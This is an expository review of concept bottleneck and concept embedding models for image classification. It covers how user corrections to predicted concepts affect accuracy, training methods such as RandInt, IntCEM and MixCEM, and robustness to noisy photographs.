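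Their explanation is that the label predictor learns how concept scores and residual units ordinarily occur together, and a correction changes one without the other. The experiments did not measure how far the corrected states were from ordinary ones, so this remains an interpretation. However, Verghese and colleagues proved that corrections can do arbitrarily large damage even when each concept's information stays in its own score and the residual holds almost everything the concepts leave out.

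Designers can limit the bypass instead of removing it. According to *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), a larger side-channel may improve accuracy but makes the concepts less important to the prediction. The model it describes randomly drops the entire side-channel during training, which encourages the label predictor to use the concepts where it can. Users can also turn off the side-channel at test time to get a prediction based on concepts alone.

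### Right and deliberately wrong corrections

The first intervention tests of CEMs, in 2022, used CUB and a face task built to have too few concepts. The experimenters took the eight most evenly balanced attributes in CelebA and made each of their 256 combinations a class, but gave the models labels for only six of the attributes. Knowing all six still leaves four possible classes, so the remaining information has to come from the photograph. Embeddings should help most when concept labels are incomplete in this way.

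The experimenters corrected randomly chosen concepts and averaged the results over five training runs. On faces, CEMs trained with RandInt performed far better than plain CBMs after these corrections. On birds, where the concepts describe the species almost completely, most plain CBMs responded better to corrections than the CEM did. The embedding's extra capacity thus helps interventions most when the concept list is incomplete.

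*Concept Embedding Models* also tests interventions that set concepts to the wrong values, since people who correct a model make mistakes too. Plain CBMs lost accuracy quickly. CEMs lost little accuracy after a few errors but declined as errors accumulated, while hybrid models hardly changed. The paper suggests that a wrong embedding still carries useful information about the label. For example, if a user mistakenly marks a gull's wings as dark, the model switches to c⁻, which it also computed from the photograph of the gull.

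The embeddings for white wings support this explanation. In a two-dimensional plot, they form two clear clusters, one for birds with white wings and one for birds without, and each cluster contains smaller groups of birds of the same species. In the paper's examples, an embedding's nearest neighbours also tend to be birds of the same species. An embedding labelled "white wings" therefore also contains a good deal of information about the bird's species.

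This also makes it hard to judge how well an embedding represents its concept. The 2022 paper clustered photographs by their embeddings and scored how well the clusters matched the concept labels. On birds, CEMs scored 86.1 out of 100 and plain CBMs 80.8, but a network with no concept training scored 82.1. The paper suggests that this may be because some attributes occur only in particular species, so a network that groups birds by species also groups them by attribute.

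The tolerance may also make correct interventions change the prediction less. If c⁻ still identifies the gull when it should not be in use, switching to c⁺ has less of an error to repair. In newer tests on birds in *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (Huang, Lai and Yue, 2025), a CEM gained less from true concept values than a plain CBM did. It also lost less from wrong values than a CBM trained to keep the internal features for each concept together. Huang and colleagues ran each model only once, and the CEM started at 68.8% accuracy against the plain CBM's 65.3%, so it had slightly less room to improve. They read the results as a sign that the more responsive models bypass their concepts less, but they did not measure the bypass directly.

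Low damage from corrections can therefore be misleading. Lai and colleagues separate the effect of corrections into harm, the average increase in loss from corrections that make a prediction worse, and useful gain, the average decrease from those that make it better:

loss after correction = loss before correction + harm − useful gain.

A model that ignored every correction would have no harm and no gain. A less extreme case comes from CEMs that classify breast lesions in ultrasound images as benign or malignant. One version was trained to minimise its average loss over the possible corrections to each training image, and the other to minimise its largest loss over them. Starting from the same uncorrected predictions, the second version had less harm from corrections, but its gain fell by more than its harm did. Its loss after correction was higher in all 21 comparisons, across seven combinations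 of training data and three test sets.

These models predicted concepts poorly, on some data less accurately than always guessing the most common value. When Lai and colleagues looked only at images where most concepts were already right, they found no clear difference in the loss after correction. So the result applies mainly to models that need many corrections. It also shows why the 2022 experiments were right to test interventions with both correct and wrong values, since testing only wrong values makes a hybrid model look very robust and hides its weakness with correct ones.

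### Correcting a sub-concept

An ordinary CEM treats its concepts as separate, so a user could label a kitchen photograph as showing onions but no vegetables. *Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) rules out such combinations by making onions a sub-concept of vegetables in the network itself. In its hierarchical CEM, a parent concept can have positive sub-concepts, which occur only when the parent is present, and negative ones, which occur only when it is absent.

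The network first computes a preliminary "present" embedding for the parent, and from it an embedding cⱼ and a probability pⱼ for each positive sub-concept. The parent's final "present" embedding is the weighted sum

c⁺ = p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + … .

The largest pⱼ, written p⁺, is one estimate of the parent's probability. The negative sub-concepts yield c⁻ and p⁻ in the same way, and 1 − p⁻ is the second estimate. The network averages the two to get the parent's probability, p = (p⁺ + 1 − p⁻)/2, and mixes c⁺ and c⁻ as in an ordinary CEM.

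An intervention then depends on what the user knows:

- If the user corrects the parent, the network switches to c⁺ or c⁻ and keeps the sub-concept probabilities it predicted.
- If the user says that a positive sub-concept is absent, its probability becomes 0.
- If the user says that a positive sub-concept is present, its probability becomes 1, those of its siblings become 0, and the parent becomes present too. The parent's embedding is then the embedding of that one sub-concept.

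Suppose the embeddings for onions and carrots are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the network gives them probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1. The "present" embedding for vegetables is then (0.2, 0.1). If the user says there are onions, it becomes (1, 0). If the user says only that there are vegetables, it stays at (0.2, 0.1), which is much shorter and may give the label predictor only weak evidence. The formulas produce a short embedding whenever the network has overlooked the parent, because p is at least half of p⁺, so a parent with a probability of 0.1 cannot have a positive sub-concept above about 0.2. The short embeddings caused no visible trouble in practice, since corrections to parent concepts worked as well as in ordinary CEMs.

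The rule for a sub-concept that is present fits best when only one sub-concept can be present at a time. A photograph may show both onions and carrots, but confirming the onions sets the carrots to 0. The hierarchy guarantees that the onion and vegetable concepts are consistent, although it may remove a concept that the network had detected correctly.

Training such a model would normally require labels for every sub-concept. Hill and colleagues instead find sub-concepts in a CEM trained only on the parent concepts. They split each parent's embeddings by whether the CEM predicted the concept to be present, then train a sparse autoencoder on each group. A sparse autoencoder is a network that reconstructs its input from a small number of active features. Each feature becomes a candidate sub-concept, and the photographs that activate it become its positive examples.

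A user can correct such a sub-concept only if its meaning is clear. In a study on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, 20 participants agreed 55% of the time that an image showed the sub-concept the method had assigned to it, compared with 1% for randomly chosen images. For the other datasets, Hill and colleagues matched the features to held-back concept labels and left out features without a good match, so their intervention tests cover the sub-concepts that were easiest to interpret.

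In those tests, correcting sub-concepts usually raised accuracy, although some corrections had no effect or lowered it very slightly. On birds and on computer-generated kitchens, corrections helped the hierarchical model more than they helped an ordinary CEM with the same concepts side by side. In a hierarchical model without labels for the sub-concepts, corrections could reduce accuracy. Before any intervention, the hierarchical model was less accurate on birds, identifying 74% of species compared with 79% for the ordinary CEM with the same concepts.

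*Digging Deeper* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026), from the same team, adds further levels to the hierarchy, so that a user can correct "red apple" as well as "apple". A learned layer replaces the weighted sum and compresses the sub-concept embeddings into the parent's embedding. Confirming a sub-concept can still update its parent. Accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of the two-level model, but again some corrections had no effect or made predictions worse. A hierarchy enforces only the relationships it contains, so correcting a bird's wings still leaves its belly unchanged unless both belong to the same branch.

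## Training the model with interventions

Intervention training prepares the label predictor for edited states, but it does not make those states resemble unedited ones. This is clearest in the fine-tuning method of Laguna and colleagues, which freezes the probe and the layers that produce the activation. Tuning therefore changes only how the later layers respond to an edited activation z′. The activation itself stays the same, as does its distance from ordinary activations.

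A test of how realistic the edits are would therefore show no improvement, no matter how well the model handled them. The label predictor learns only from the edits used in training, so the results depend on how closely those edits match the ones users make later.

### Randomized interventions

RandInt is the simplest version. For each training photograph and each concept, it intervenes with probability p_int. The label predictor then receives

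c·c⁺ + (1 − c)·c⁻ with probability p_int,
p·c⁺ + (1 − p)·c⁻ otherwise,

where c is the true value of the concept (0 or 1) and p is the network's estimate. After training, the model uses p for every concept that the user leaves alone.

Suppose the photograph shows white wings and RandInt sets that concept. The mixture then contains only c⁺, so the task loss updates c⁺ at full strength and does not update c⁻. The concept loss still updates both embeddings, because the network computes p from both. RandInt increases the task gradient on c⁺ most when the network wrongly gives the concept a low probability. At p = 0.1, a p_int of 0.25 raises the average task gradient on c⁺ from 0.1 of its full strength to 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.325.

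*Concept Embedding Models* compares RandInt with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training so that a network cannot rely too heavily on any one of them. RandInt supplies the correct values of randomly chosen concepts rather than removing information. Each random choice of concepts defines a slightly different model, and training in effect averages over all of these models. In any one of them, some embeddings learn only from the concept labels, while others also learn from the species labels.

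The experimenters chose p_int by testing several values on the bird dataset. Higher values slightly lowered accuracy without interventions and made corrections much more effective, but the improvement levelled off at around 0.25. They used 0.25 for every dataset. Corrections helped CEMs trained with RandInt far more than CEMs trained without it.

Other bottlenecks benefited much less. With the same p_int, plain CBMs improved slightly on birds and got worse on faces. *Concept Embedding Models* attributes this to a blocked gradient. When RandInt overwrites a plain CBM's score with 0 or 1, the label predictor receives a constant, so the task loss can no longer adjust the network that produced the score. If the concepts describe the label incompletely, as on faces, the label predictor may learn to depend less on each of them. If they describe it completely, raising p_int toward 1 makes training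 more like training the label predictor on true concept values, and Koh and colleagues had already found that predictors trained that way respond well to corrections. In a CEM, the task loss can still improve the embedding after RandInt has selected it, because the network computes that embedding from the photograph.

The same gradient can also widen the bypass, because it further rewards the model for encoding information about the species, not just the wings, in the embedding that a user will later select. Better accuracy after a correction therefore does not prove that the model uses the concept better.

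### How many interventions RandInt covers

With 112 concepts and p_int = 0.25, RandInt sets 112 × 0.25 = 28 concepts in an average training example. The standard deviation is √(112 × 0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 4.6, so about 95% of examples have between 19 and 37 concepts set. The chance of setting at least half the concepts is about one in 90 million, and the chance of setting all 112 is 0.25¹¹², or about 4 × 10⁻⁶⁸. Training on CUB goes through about 6,000 photographs at most 300 times, or 1.8 million examples, so it will most likely never include an example with half its concepts set, although the tests correct up to all 112.

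RandInt leaves all 112 concepts unedited with probability 0.75¹¹², or about 10⁻¹⁴, so the label predictor practically never trains on a state with no edits either.

Training also differs from testing in how it treats related concepts. The tests correct a whole group, such as wing colour, at once, but RandInt draws each concept separately. For a group of four concepts, the average size, it sets all four in only one example in 256. More often, it sets "white wings" to present and leaves the network's mistaken probability for "black wings" unchanged.

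These figures overstate the gap, because setting a concept that the network already predicts confidently and correctly changes very little. If p is 0.99 and the wings are white, the intervention moves the mixture by 1% of the distance between c⁻ and c⁺. Models of this kind get about 95% of the bird concepts right, which leaves roughly six errors per photograph. If the other predictions are confident, correcting only those six concepts gives nearly the same state as correcting all of them. RandInt sets all of any given six concepts in about one example in 4,000, or hundreds of times over training. It sets none of them in 18% of examples, so nearly unedited states are common too.

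This works less well for photographs with many errors, where users have the most to correct. If the network gets 20 concepts wrong, the chance that RandInt sets all of them is about 10⁻¹². Networks also usually make fewer mistakes on their training photographs than on new ones, so RandInt has fewer errors to correct during training than users will find later.

### Learning which corrections to expect

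Espinosa Zarlenga, Weller and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Receive Help*, criticised RandInt on two grounds. It penalises a wrong label by the same amount no matter how many concepts have been set, so training doesn't particularly encourage the model to become more accurate as more concepts are corrected. It also treats every concept as equally likely to be corrected, although a sensible user would start with the most useful ones.

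Their intervention-aware CEM, or IntCEM, adds a small network called an intervention policy. The policy reads the current bottleneck and the list of concepts already corrected, and outputs a probability for each concept group as the next one to correct. A training step on birds then works as follows:

1. Set each concept group to its true values with probability 0.25.
2. Draw a number T of further corrections, from 1 up to a maximum that rises from 2 to 6 as training goes on.
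3. Sample a group from the policy, set it to its true values, update the bottleneck, and repeat until there are T corrections.
4. Predict the label twice, once from the state before these T corrections and once from the state after them.

The prediction loss combines the two label losses:

L_pred = (L_start + γ^T·L_end)/(1 + γ^T).

With γ = 1.1, the value used in the main experiments, the final prediction has 52% of the weight when T = 1 and 64% when T = 6. The method does not seem to depend on this heavier penalty for late errors. Values of γ from 0.5 to 2 gave similar results on birds, even though a γ below 1 gives the final prediction less weight than the first.

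Another term in the loss trains the policy to imitate an oracle called Skyline. At each step, Skyline picks the concept whose true value would most increase the probability of the correct label. Skyline needs that label, so it is available only in training. The policy has to learn to make similar choices from the bottleneck alone. A smooth approximation to the random choice in step 3 also lets the prediction loss train the policy. As in an ordinary CEM, a concept loss keeps the concept predictions accurate.

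The table shows the percentage of labels each model predicted correctly when the experimenters corrected randomly chosen groups. The comparison CEM used RandInt. The version without a policy picked the training corrections at random.

| Data and model | No corrections | 25% corrected | 50% corrected | All corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, CEM | 79.0 | 84.1 | 89.7 | 96.8 |
| Birds, IntCEM | 78.0 | 88.5 | 96.1 | 99.9 |
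| Birds, IntCEM without a policy | – | 88.5 | 95.9 | 99.9 |
| Faces, CEM | 31.0 | 33.3 | 38.8 | 48.1 |
| Faces, IntCEM | 38.1 | 42.3 | 52.0 | 70.0 |
| Faces, IntCEM without a policy | – | 33.5 | 40.7 | 53.4 |

On the bird data, the learned policy barely changed how well the model used random corrections. The gain over RandInt must come from the rest of the procedure, which sets more concepts per example, sets them in groups as in the tests, and trains on the label both before and after the extra corrections. The experiments do not separate the effects of these changes.

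The bird results also show that training doesn't have to cover every intervention. The first step sets seven of the 28 groups on average and the policy adds at most six, so IntCEM almost never trains on a state with every group set. It still reached 99.9% when the experimenters corrected all 28 groups. This fits the earlier argument that a fully corrected state differs from familiar ones in only a few concepts.

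On faces, most of the gain disappeared without the policy. With the policy, IntCEM reached 52.0% after random corrections to half the concepts, while an ordinary CEM never exceeded 48.6%, even when Skyline picked its corrections. The six labelled attributes leave four possible classes for each face, and plain CBMs reached only about 30% after users had corrected all six. IntCEM could reach 70% only if its embeddings carried a good deal of information about the two unlabelled attributes. The policy may encourage this, though the experiments did not test it. Its training target depends on the true label, so embeddings that help predict the target will tend to carry information about the label too.

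Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues looked for such leakage by measuring how well each concept's representation predicts the other concepts. On a scale of 0 to 100, IntCEM scored 50.9 on faces and the CEM 40.6. On birds the scores were 45.9 and 42.5, but the CEM scored higher when only a quarter of the bird concept groups were used, and the scores varied by several points between runs. The researchers suggest that leakage may be a healthy by-product of richer representations. That is reasonable if the user wants the right species, but it is a drawback if they want to know how much the wings alone matter, because switching to c⁺ also brings in other evidence from the photograph.

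They also added IntCEM's losses to plain CBMs. Models whose bottleneck held probabilities did not benefit. Models whose bottleneck held logits improved only after many corrections, and their results varied widely between runs. The suggested reason is again that a fixed value in the bottleneck blocks the gradient.

The policy was good at choosing which concept to correct next but did not clearly beat existing rules. When it chose a quarter of the bird concept groups to correct, IntCEM reached 94.1% accuracy. A rule that combines the network's uncertainty about a concept with the expected change in the label reached 94.7%, though it takes longer to compute.

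### Training only the spread of a correction

In the post-hoc stochastic CBM of Hoffmann and colleagues, a covariance matrix determines how a correction to one concept changes the others. The version trained with interventions draws 20 random sets of concepts for each photograph, each containing 20% of the concepts, or about 22 of the 112. For each set, the training loop

1. gives the chosen concepts logits whose probabilities are very close to 0 or 1, according to their true values;
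2. updates the remaining logits with the conditional Gaussian formula;
3. samples yes-or-no concept values and predicts the species from them;
4. computes the loss on the concepts and the species.

It then averages the loss over the 20 sets, which makes the gradient less noisy. The number of corrected concepts is fixed, whereas under RandInt it varies from example to example. Using more than 20 sets per photograph did not help.

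The label predictor is frozen here, so it cannot adapt to edited states. Training instead adjusts the covariance so that uncorrected concepts take values that suit the label predictor. This leaves less room for improvement than retraining the label predictor would, and the average gain over the correction curve was only about 0.2 percentage points. The model needed about 20 corrections to overtake a stochastic CBM trained from scratch. The stochastic CBM was not trained with interventions, and Hoffmann and colleagues note that it might also benefit from them.

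### Fine-tuning an ordinary network

For a network without a concept layer, Laguna and colleagues first define a measure of how much interventions help. A network's intervenability is the average drop in its label loss when a user intervenes:

intervenability = E[L_y(f(z), y) − L_y(f(z′), y)].

Here L_y is the label loss, f is the label predictor, and z′ is the edited activation that the probe recipe finds for the user's concept values c′. E averages over labelled examples and over a distribution π of the values users might enter. In the main experiments, π sets a random subset of concepts to their true values. A negative result means interventions make predictions worse on average.

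High intervenability is not always desirable. A network that already represents every concept perfectly has little to gain from being told their values, and one whose task has nothing to do with the concepts should ignore them. Because the measure is a difference, a network could also score higher by making worse predictions before the intervention. The fine-tuning objective therefore uses the two losses themselves:

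minimise E[(1 − β)·L_y(f(z), y) + β·L_y(f(z′), y)],

where β, which is greater than 0 and at most 1, sets the weight of the edited activations. The experiments use β = 1 and train only the label predictor. At each step, the procedure sets a random half of the concepts to their true values, searches for z′ by gradient descent, and updates f to predict the label from it. If the earlier layers changed too, the probe would no longer fit their activations and would need retraining as well. Freezing them avoids this and keeps the activations usable for other tasks.

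With β = 1, however, the loss leaves out unedited activations, so the label predictor no longer trains on the inputs it receives when nobody intervenes. This did little harm on most datasets, but on CUB the tuned network was visibly less accurate without interventions than the original. Laguna and colleagues attribute the drop to a weak association between the bird concepts and the network's activations. Leaving unedited activations out of the loss may also contribute. Training with β below 1 would be an easy way to test this, since the earlier layers could stay frozen.

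The experiments compared the tuned network with the original network, a CBM trained from scratch, and three other ways of using the same concept labels. A post-hoc CBM feeds the probe's concept predictions into a new label predictor. Multitask fine-tuning trains the network to predict the concepts as well as the label. The third method appends the concept values to the activation, using 0.5 for any value not supplied.

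On synthetic data in which the concepts fully determine the label, the tuned network responded to corrections about as well as the CBM. When the concepts were incomplete, the original network was more accurate than the CBM, and the tuned network kept that advantage while responding better to corrections. The other fine-tuning methods helped less or did harm, and corrections made the post-hoc CBM worse. On animal photographs, the tuned network outperformed the CBM. It also outperformed the other fine-tuned networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, where a language model proposed the concepts and an image-text model labelled them.

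The hardest test used chest X-rays from two collections, MIMIC-CXR from Boston and CheXpert from Stanford, which come with 14 labels extracted from radiologists' reports. The network had to predict one label, whether the report recorded any finding, and the other 13, such as fracture and pneumonia, served as concepts. Correcting these concepts helped the network only after fine-tuning, which also made it outperform the CBM. The post-hoc CBM improved only slightly, stayed the same or got worse.

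The original network's failure is striking because the individual findings together contain most of the information in the label. That overlap also makes the task easy for the tuned label predictor. It trains on activations that the procedure has edited to contain the true concept values, and it could learn to use those edits almost as if they were the labels. The predictor would then be useful to a doctor who enters a missed fracture, but this would not show that the network used its own evidence of fractures in the same way before tuning.

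An experiment with a different distance function also suggests that the label predictor adapts to whatever edits it receives. Editing with cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between activations, slightly reduced one measure of the original network's performance on animal photographs. Fine-tuning with the same distance made interventions effective again, so tuning can compensate for a poorly chosen edit without making the edit more realistic.

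### Labels, compute and ordinary accuracy

The methods differ most in how many concept labels they need and how long they take to train. In the table, AUROC measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

| Method | Concept labels | Compute | Performance without interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RandInt | All training examples | Almost no extra | Slightly lower on birds as p_int rises |
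| IntCEM | All training examples | About twice the training time of a CEM | Birds: 78.0%, against 79.0% for a CEM; faces: 38.1%, against 31.0% |
| Post-hoc stochastic CBM with interventions | All training examples | About 19 times as long as training the same module without interventions | Birds: almost unchanged |
| Fine-tuning for intervenability | A smaller, separate set | 10 minutes to an hour with a pretrained network | X-rays: AUROC 0.808, against 0.789 before tuning; visibly lower on birds |

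IntCEM takes longer to train because each pass through the data takes 59% longer and it needs 29% more passes, though the number of passes varied a lot between runs. Its accuracy without interventions depends on the weight training gives to rewarding the policy. On birds, raising this weight from 1 to 5 lowered species accuracy from 78.0% to 76.2% and made concept predictions worse. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that training a model to rely on interventions lets it make more mistakes without them. A low weight therefore suits settings where users are expected to intervene only occasionally.

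Fine-tuning for intervenability needs the fewest labels. On the synthetic data, interventions still had a clear effect with only 0.5% of the original labelled set, or about 50 examples. Fine-tuning also improved the X-ray network's predicted probabilities, lowering their Brier score, a measure of squared error, from 0.444 to 0.314. The post-hoc CBM achieved a similar score, 0.301, without intervention training.

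### When users intervene differently

The post-hoc stochastic CBM shows most clearly what happens when real interventions differ from those in training. Hoffmann and colleagues varied how the user's values entered the model and the method for choosing the next concept to correct. The table gives average accuracy over the correction curve, in percent, with one covariance matrix for all photographs.

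| Order of corrections and values used | Plain CBM | Stochastic, trained without interventions | Stochastic, trained with interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most uncertain first, probabilities near 0 or 1 | 96 | 97 | 97 |
| Most uncertain first, confidence region | – | 97 | 94 |
| Most uncertain first, training percentiles | 96 | 97 | 90 |
| Random order, probabilities near 0 or 1 | 89 | 91 | 88 |
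| Random order, confidence region | – | 91 | 83 |
| Random order, training percentiles | 89 | 88 | 78 |

When interventions started with the most uncertain concepts, the type of value substantially affected only the model trained with interventions, which had adapted to near-certain values.

When concepts were corrected in random order, the model trained with interventions did worse than the plain CBM, even with the values it had trained on. Hoffmann and colleagues write that both stochastic variants beat the plain CBM in this setting, but this is not true of the variant trained with interventions in their own averages. The cause is unclear, since training also picks concepts at random. One remaining difference is that training always corrects about 22 concepts, while the test corrects anywhere from none to all 112.

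The length of the training interventions mattered for IntCEM as well. When training added only one correction after the initial random ones, or when the initial step already set 75% of the groups, accuracy rose more slowly as users made corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues recommend setting each group in the initial step with a probability of at most 0.5, followed by a maximum of 5 to 10 further corrections.

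All four methods train only on true concept values, so the model learns to rely on whatever the user enters. IntCEM's accuracy fell drastically after a handful of deliberately wrong corrections, and fell further when its own policy selected the concepts that received them. An ordinary CEM lost much less accuracy after a few such errors.

Even a careful user can trigger this problem on CUB, because its labels apply to whole species. A birdwatcher who correctly reports that the wings in one photograph look dark may contradict the species label, which was used as ground truth when training the model.

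## Intervening when the input itself is unusual

A network is most likely to miss a concept when a photograph is noisy, blurred or badly lit, so that is when users have the most reason to correct it. A birdwatcher can often still see white wings in such a photograph. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga et al.) tested these corrections and found that concept embeddings, which respond well to corrections on ordinary photographs, can respond very badly to them on unusual ones.

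### Leakage poisoning

A CEM computes both embeddings of each concept from the photograph's code h. Suppose noise changes the code to h + δ. If we leave out the function a for simplicity, the "present" embedding for white wings becomes W⁺h + b⁺ + W⁺δ. When the birdwatcher sets p to 1, the model selects this vector, including the error W⁺δ. Correcting all the other concepts does not help, because their embeddings come from the same altered code. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning, in which the bypass that normally brings in useful information brings in the corruption instead.

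In a plain CBM whose bottleneck holds probabilities, a corrected entry is 0 or 1. Once the user has corrected every concept, the bottleneck no longer depends on the photograph, so a clean photograph and a noisy copy get the same prediction.

The main test used "salt and pepper" noise, which set up to 5% of an image's colour values to their maximum and up to 5% to zero. Before any corrections, this noise sharply reduced every model's accuracy. With labels for a quarter of the bird concepts, the CEM's accuracy fell from 74.4% to 6.8%. The experimenters then supplied true concept values in random order. The table shows each model's accuracy once it had all these values, first for clean photographs and then for noisy ones. ProbCBM corrects concepts by inserting learned vectors that are the same for every photograph.

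| Model | Birds, all concepts | Birds, 25% of concepts | Animals, all concepts | Animals, 10% of concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CBM | 98.0 / 98.0 | 79.6 / 79.6 | 99.5 / 99.5 | 69.6 / 69.6 |
| ProbCBM | 100 / 100 | 87.8 / 87.8 | 100 / 100 | 75.6 / 75.6 |
| Hybrid CBM | 98.1 / 93.3 | 87.5 / 24.3 | 99.5 / 99.3 | 92.4 / 28.6 |
| CEM | 98.8 / 96.1 | 92.1 / 44.6 | 98.9 / 44.8 | 96.7 / 35.5 |
| IntCEM | 99.9 / 99.7 | 96.1 / 78.0 | 99.6 / 64.7 | 96.8 / 42.1 |
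| MixCEM | 99.8 / 99.9 | 96.6 / 90.4 | 100 / 100 | 98.5 / 83.7 |

Within each pair, the concept values and the label predictor are the same, so any gap must come from the part of the bottleneck that still depends on the photograph. This is strong evidence for leakage poisoning. The CEM's result on animals shows that a complete list of concepts does not always prevent it. The hybrid model recovered almost fully on animals, where it had only 50 unsupervised units alongside 85 concept scores. Its corrected scores were free of noise, whereas every embedding in the CEM still contained some.

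A different weakness of plain CBMs is that correcting their concepts can make them less accurate. On clean animal photographs, correcting every concept in a plain CBM that had 10% of the concepts lowered its accuracy from 76.3% to 69.6%. The model had probably learned to encode extra information about the species in its concept scores, which the corrections erased. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) also found that correcting several concepts can increase a CBM's error, and attributes this to information in the scores that is unrelated to the concepts.

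### A minimum standard for corrections

If the concepts leave out something that the label depends on, the model has to get it from the photograph, even after a correction. But any route that carries this information can also carry corruption. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between two goals. Accuracy should not depend on which concepts have labels. A corrected model should also do at least as well as an ideal classifier that sees only the corrected concepts, which they call bounded intervenability.

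Let S be the set of corrected concepts, c_S their true values, and M(x, c_S)_y the probability that the model gives the true label y after the correction. Bounded intervenability requires

E_test[M(x, c_S)_y] ≥ E_data[P(y | c_S)]

for every set S and every test distribution. The left side averages over the test photographs, which may be unusual, and the right side over the real data distribution. The requirement means that a bad photograph should never leave the user worse off than ignoring the photograph and using the corrected concepts alone.

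No model can meet this standard for every test distribution. Suppose two species have the same concept values, and 70% of birds with those values belong to the first. If a test set contains only the second species, in photographs that are pure noise, no model can detect that the usual proportions have changed. The standard makes more sense for shifts, such as added noise, that alter the photographs but not the relationship between concepts and labels.

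The experiments also use a slightly stricter measure than the formula. They compare the model's accuracy with that of a Bayes classifier, which always picks the most probable label for the concepts it is given. In the example, the Bayes classifier is correct 70% of the time, whereas the right side of the formula is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues approximated the Bayes classifier with a small network that takes only concept values. During training they hid each value with probability 0.25, so the network rarely saw examples with most of the concepts missing. It is therefore probably less accurate than the true Bayes classifier when the user has corrected only a few concepts. With no concepts, it got 1.2% of the animals right, although always guessing the most common of the 50 species would get at least 2%. Beating this network is therefore a more meaningful result after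 many corrections than after a few.

### How MixCEM limits the bypass

MixCEM, short for Mixture of Concept Embeddings Model, splits each embedding into a part that is the same for every photograph and a part that the model can turn down when it is uncertain:

1. For each concept, the model learns two global embeddings, g⁺ for "present" and g⁻ for "absent", which do not depend on the photograph.
2. Linear layers compute two residuals, r⁺(x) and r⁻(x), from the photograph's code.
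3. A scoring function reads g⁺ + r⁺(x) and g⁻ + r⁻(x) and outputs the concept's probability p.
4. The model adds a scaled residual to each global embedding: c⁺ = g⁺ + (1 − H(p))·r⁺(x), and likewise for c⁻.
5. It mixes c⁺ and c⁻ in proportion to p, as an ordinary CEM does, and passes the result to a linear label predictor.

H(p) is the entropy of the concept prediction in bits:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

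The entropy is 0 when the network is certain and 1 when p = 0.5. At p = 0.99 the entropy is 0.08, so the residual has a weight of 0.92. The weight falls to 0.53 at p = 0.9 and to 0 at p = 0.5. If the global embedding for white wings is (1, 0) and a noisy photograph produces the residual (0.4, −0.6), the "present" embedding is (1.37, −0.55) at p = 0.99, (1.21, −0.32) at p = 0.9 and (1, 0) at p = 0.5.

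When the birdwatcher corrects the wings, the model selects c⁺, but the residual's weight still depends on the network's own estimate of p. If the weight depended on the corrected value instead, every correction would restore the full residual, no matter how bad the photograph was.

This design relies on the network becoming less certain when the input is unusual. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that a CEM's concept predictions had higher entropy on noisy bird photographs. But a network can still be confidently wrong. If it gives white wings a probability of 0.01 because of the noise, the residual keeps 92% of its strength, just as it would at 0.99.

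To reduce overconfidence, the method calibrates the concept probabilities after training. For each concept, it fits two numbers, a and b, that turn the concept's logit ℓ into the probability σ(aℓ + b). With a = 0.5 and b = 0, for example, a probability of 0.99 becomes 0.91, and the residual's weight drops from 0.92 to 0.56. Calibration helped on noisy photographs, particularly when the concepts were incomplete. But the method fits a and b on validation photographs from the same source as the training data, so the probabilities may still be too confident on other kinds of images.

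The model also learns to work without some of its residuals by setting them to zero at random during training, with a probability of 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 depending on the dataset. At test time it draws 50 versions of the bottleneck with different residuals missing and averages their predictions. This residual dropout made little difference on bird images with an incomplete set of concepts but clearly helped on noisy photographs of faces.

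### Training without the photograph

The final component is an extra term in the loss, called the prior error:

L = L_task(y, f(ĉ)) + λ_c·L_concept(c, p) + λ_p·L_task(y, f(g)).

Here ĉ is the usual bottleneck, and g is a bottleneck built only from global embeddings, chosen according to the true concept values. The last term therefore trains the model to predict the species from the concepts without using the photograph. If noise later removes every residual and the user corrects every concept, the label predictor receives the same kind of input that this term trained it on.

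This also explains why RandInt adds little to MixCEM. RandInt almost never sets all the concepts of a bird at once, but the prior error does so for every training example. MixCEM still uses RandInt with a probability of 0.25, which generally helps on clean photographs, but much less than it helps an ordinary CEM. RandInt may still be useful because the prior error includes no examples in which a user has corrected only some of the concepts.

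MixCEM responded well to corrections even without the concept loss (λ_c = 0). The prior error and RandInt still use the true concept values to choose between embeddings, so the model can learn what each pair means. But its own concept predictions got worse, so this version would be less useful for inspecting them. Lowering λ_p made corrections less effective on both clean and noisy photographs, while values of 1 or more gave similar results. These tests used a quarter of the training data from the bird dataset with incomplete concepts.

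On the full bird dataset, one pass through the training data took 50 seconds for MixCEM, 30 for a CEM and 54 for IntCEM. MixCEM took about 4% longer than a CEM to make predictions.

### Noise, blur and different digits

On noisy bird images with a quarter of the concepts, MixCEM reached 90.4% accuracy after all corrections, slightly above the Bayes classifier's 87.6%. The CEM reached only 44.6%. On animal images with 10% of the concepts, MixCEM reached 83.7% and the Bayes classifier 76.4%. MixCEM's residuals must therefore still have carried some useful information about the label despite the noise.

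Correcting only some of the concepts helps much less. With 40% of the concept groups corrected, even MixCEM classified only 41% of the noisy bird images correctly. Accuracy was 30% for IntCEM, 23% for both ProbCBM and the plain CBM, and 18% for the CEM.

MixCEM did not perform best in every setting. On clean bird images with all concepts, IntCEM had a slightly higher average over the correction curve, 95.0% against 94.7%. On noisy face images, ProbCBM reached 63.0% after all corrections and MixCEM reached 62.5%, so MixCEM's residuals gave no advantage there over vectors that ignore the photograph.

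Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also blurred, shrank, rotated and rescaled photographs of birds and animals. MixCEM again did better than the other models after corrections. When they shrank the images to a quarter of their size, its lead over CEMs and IntCEMs reached about 20 percentage points.

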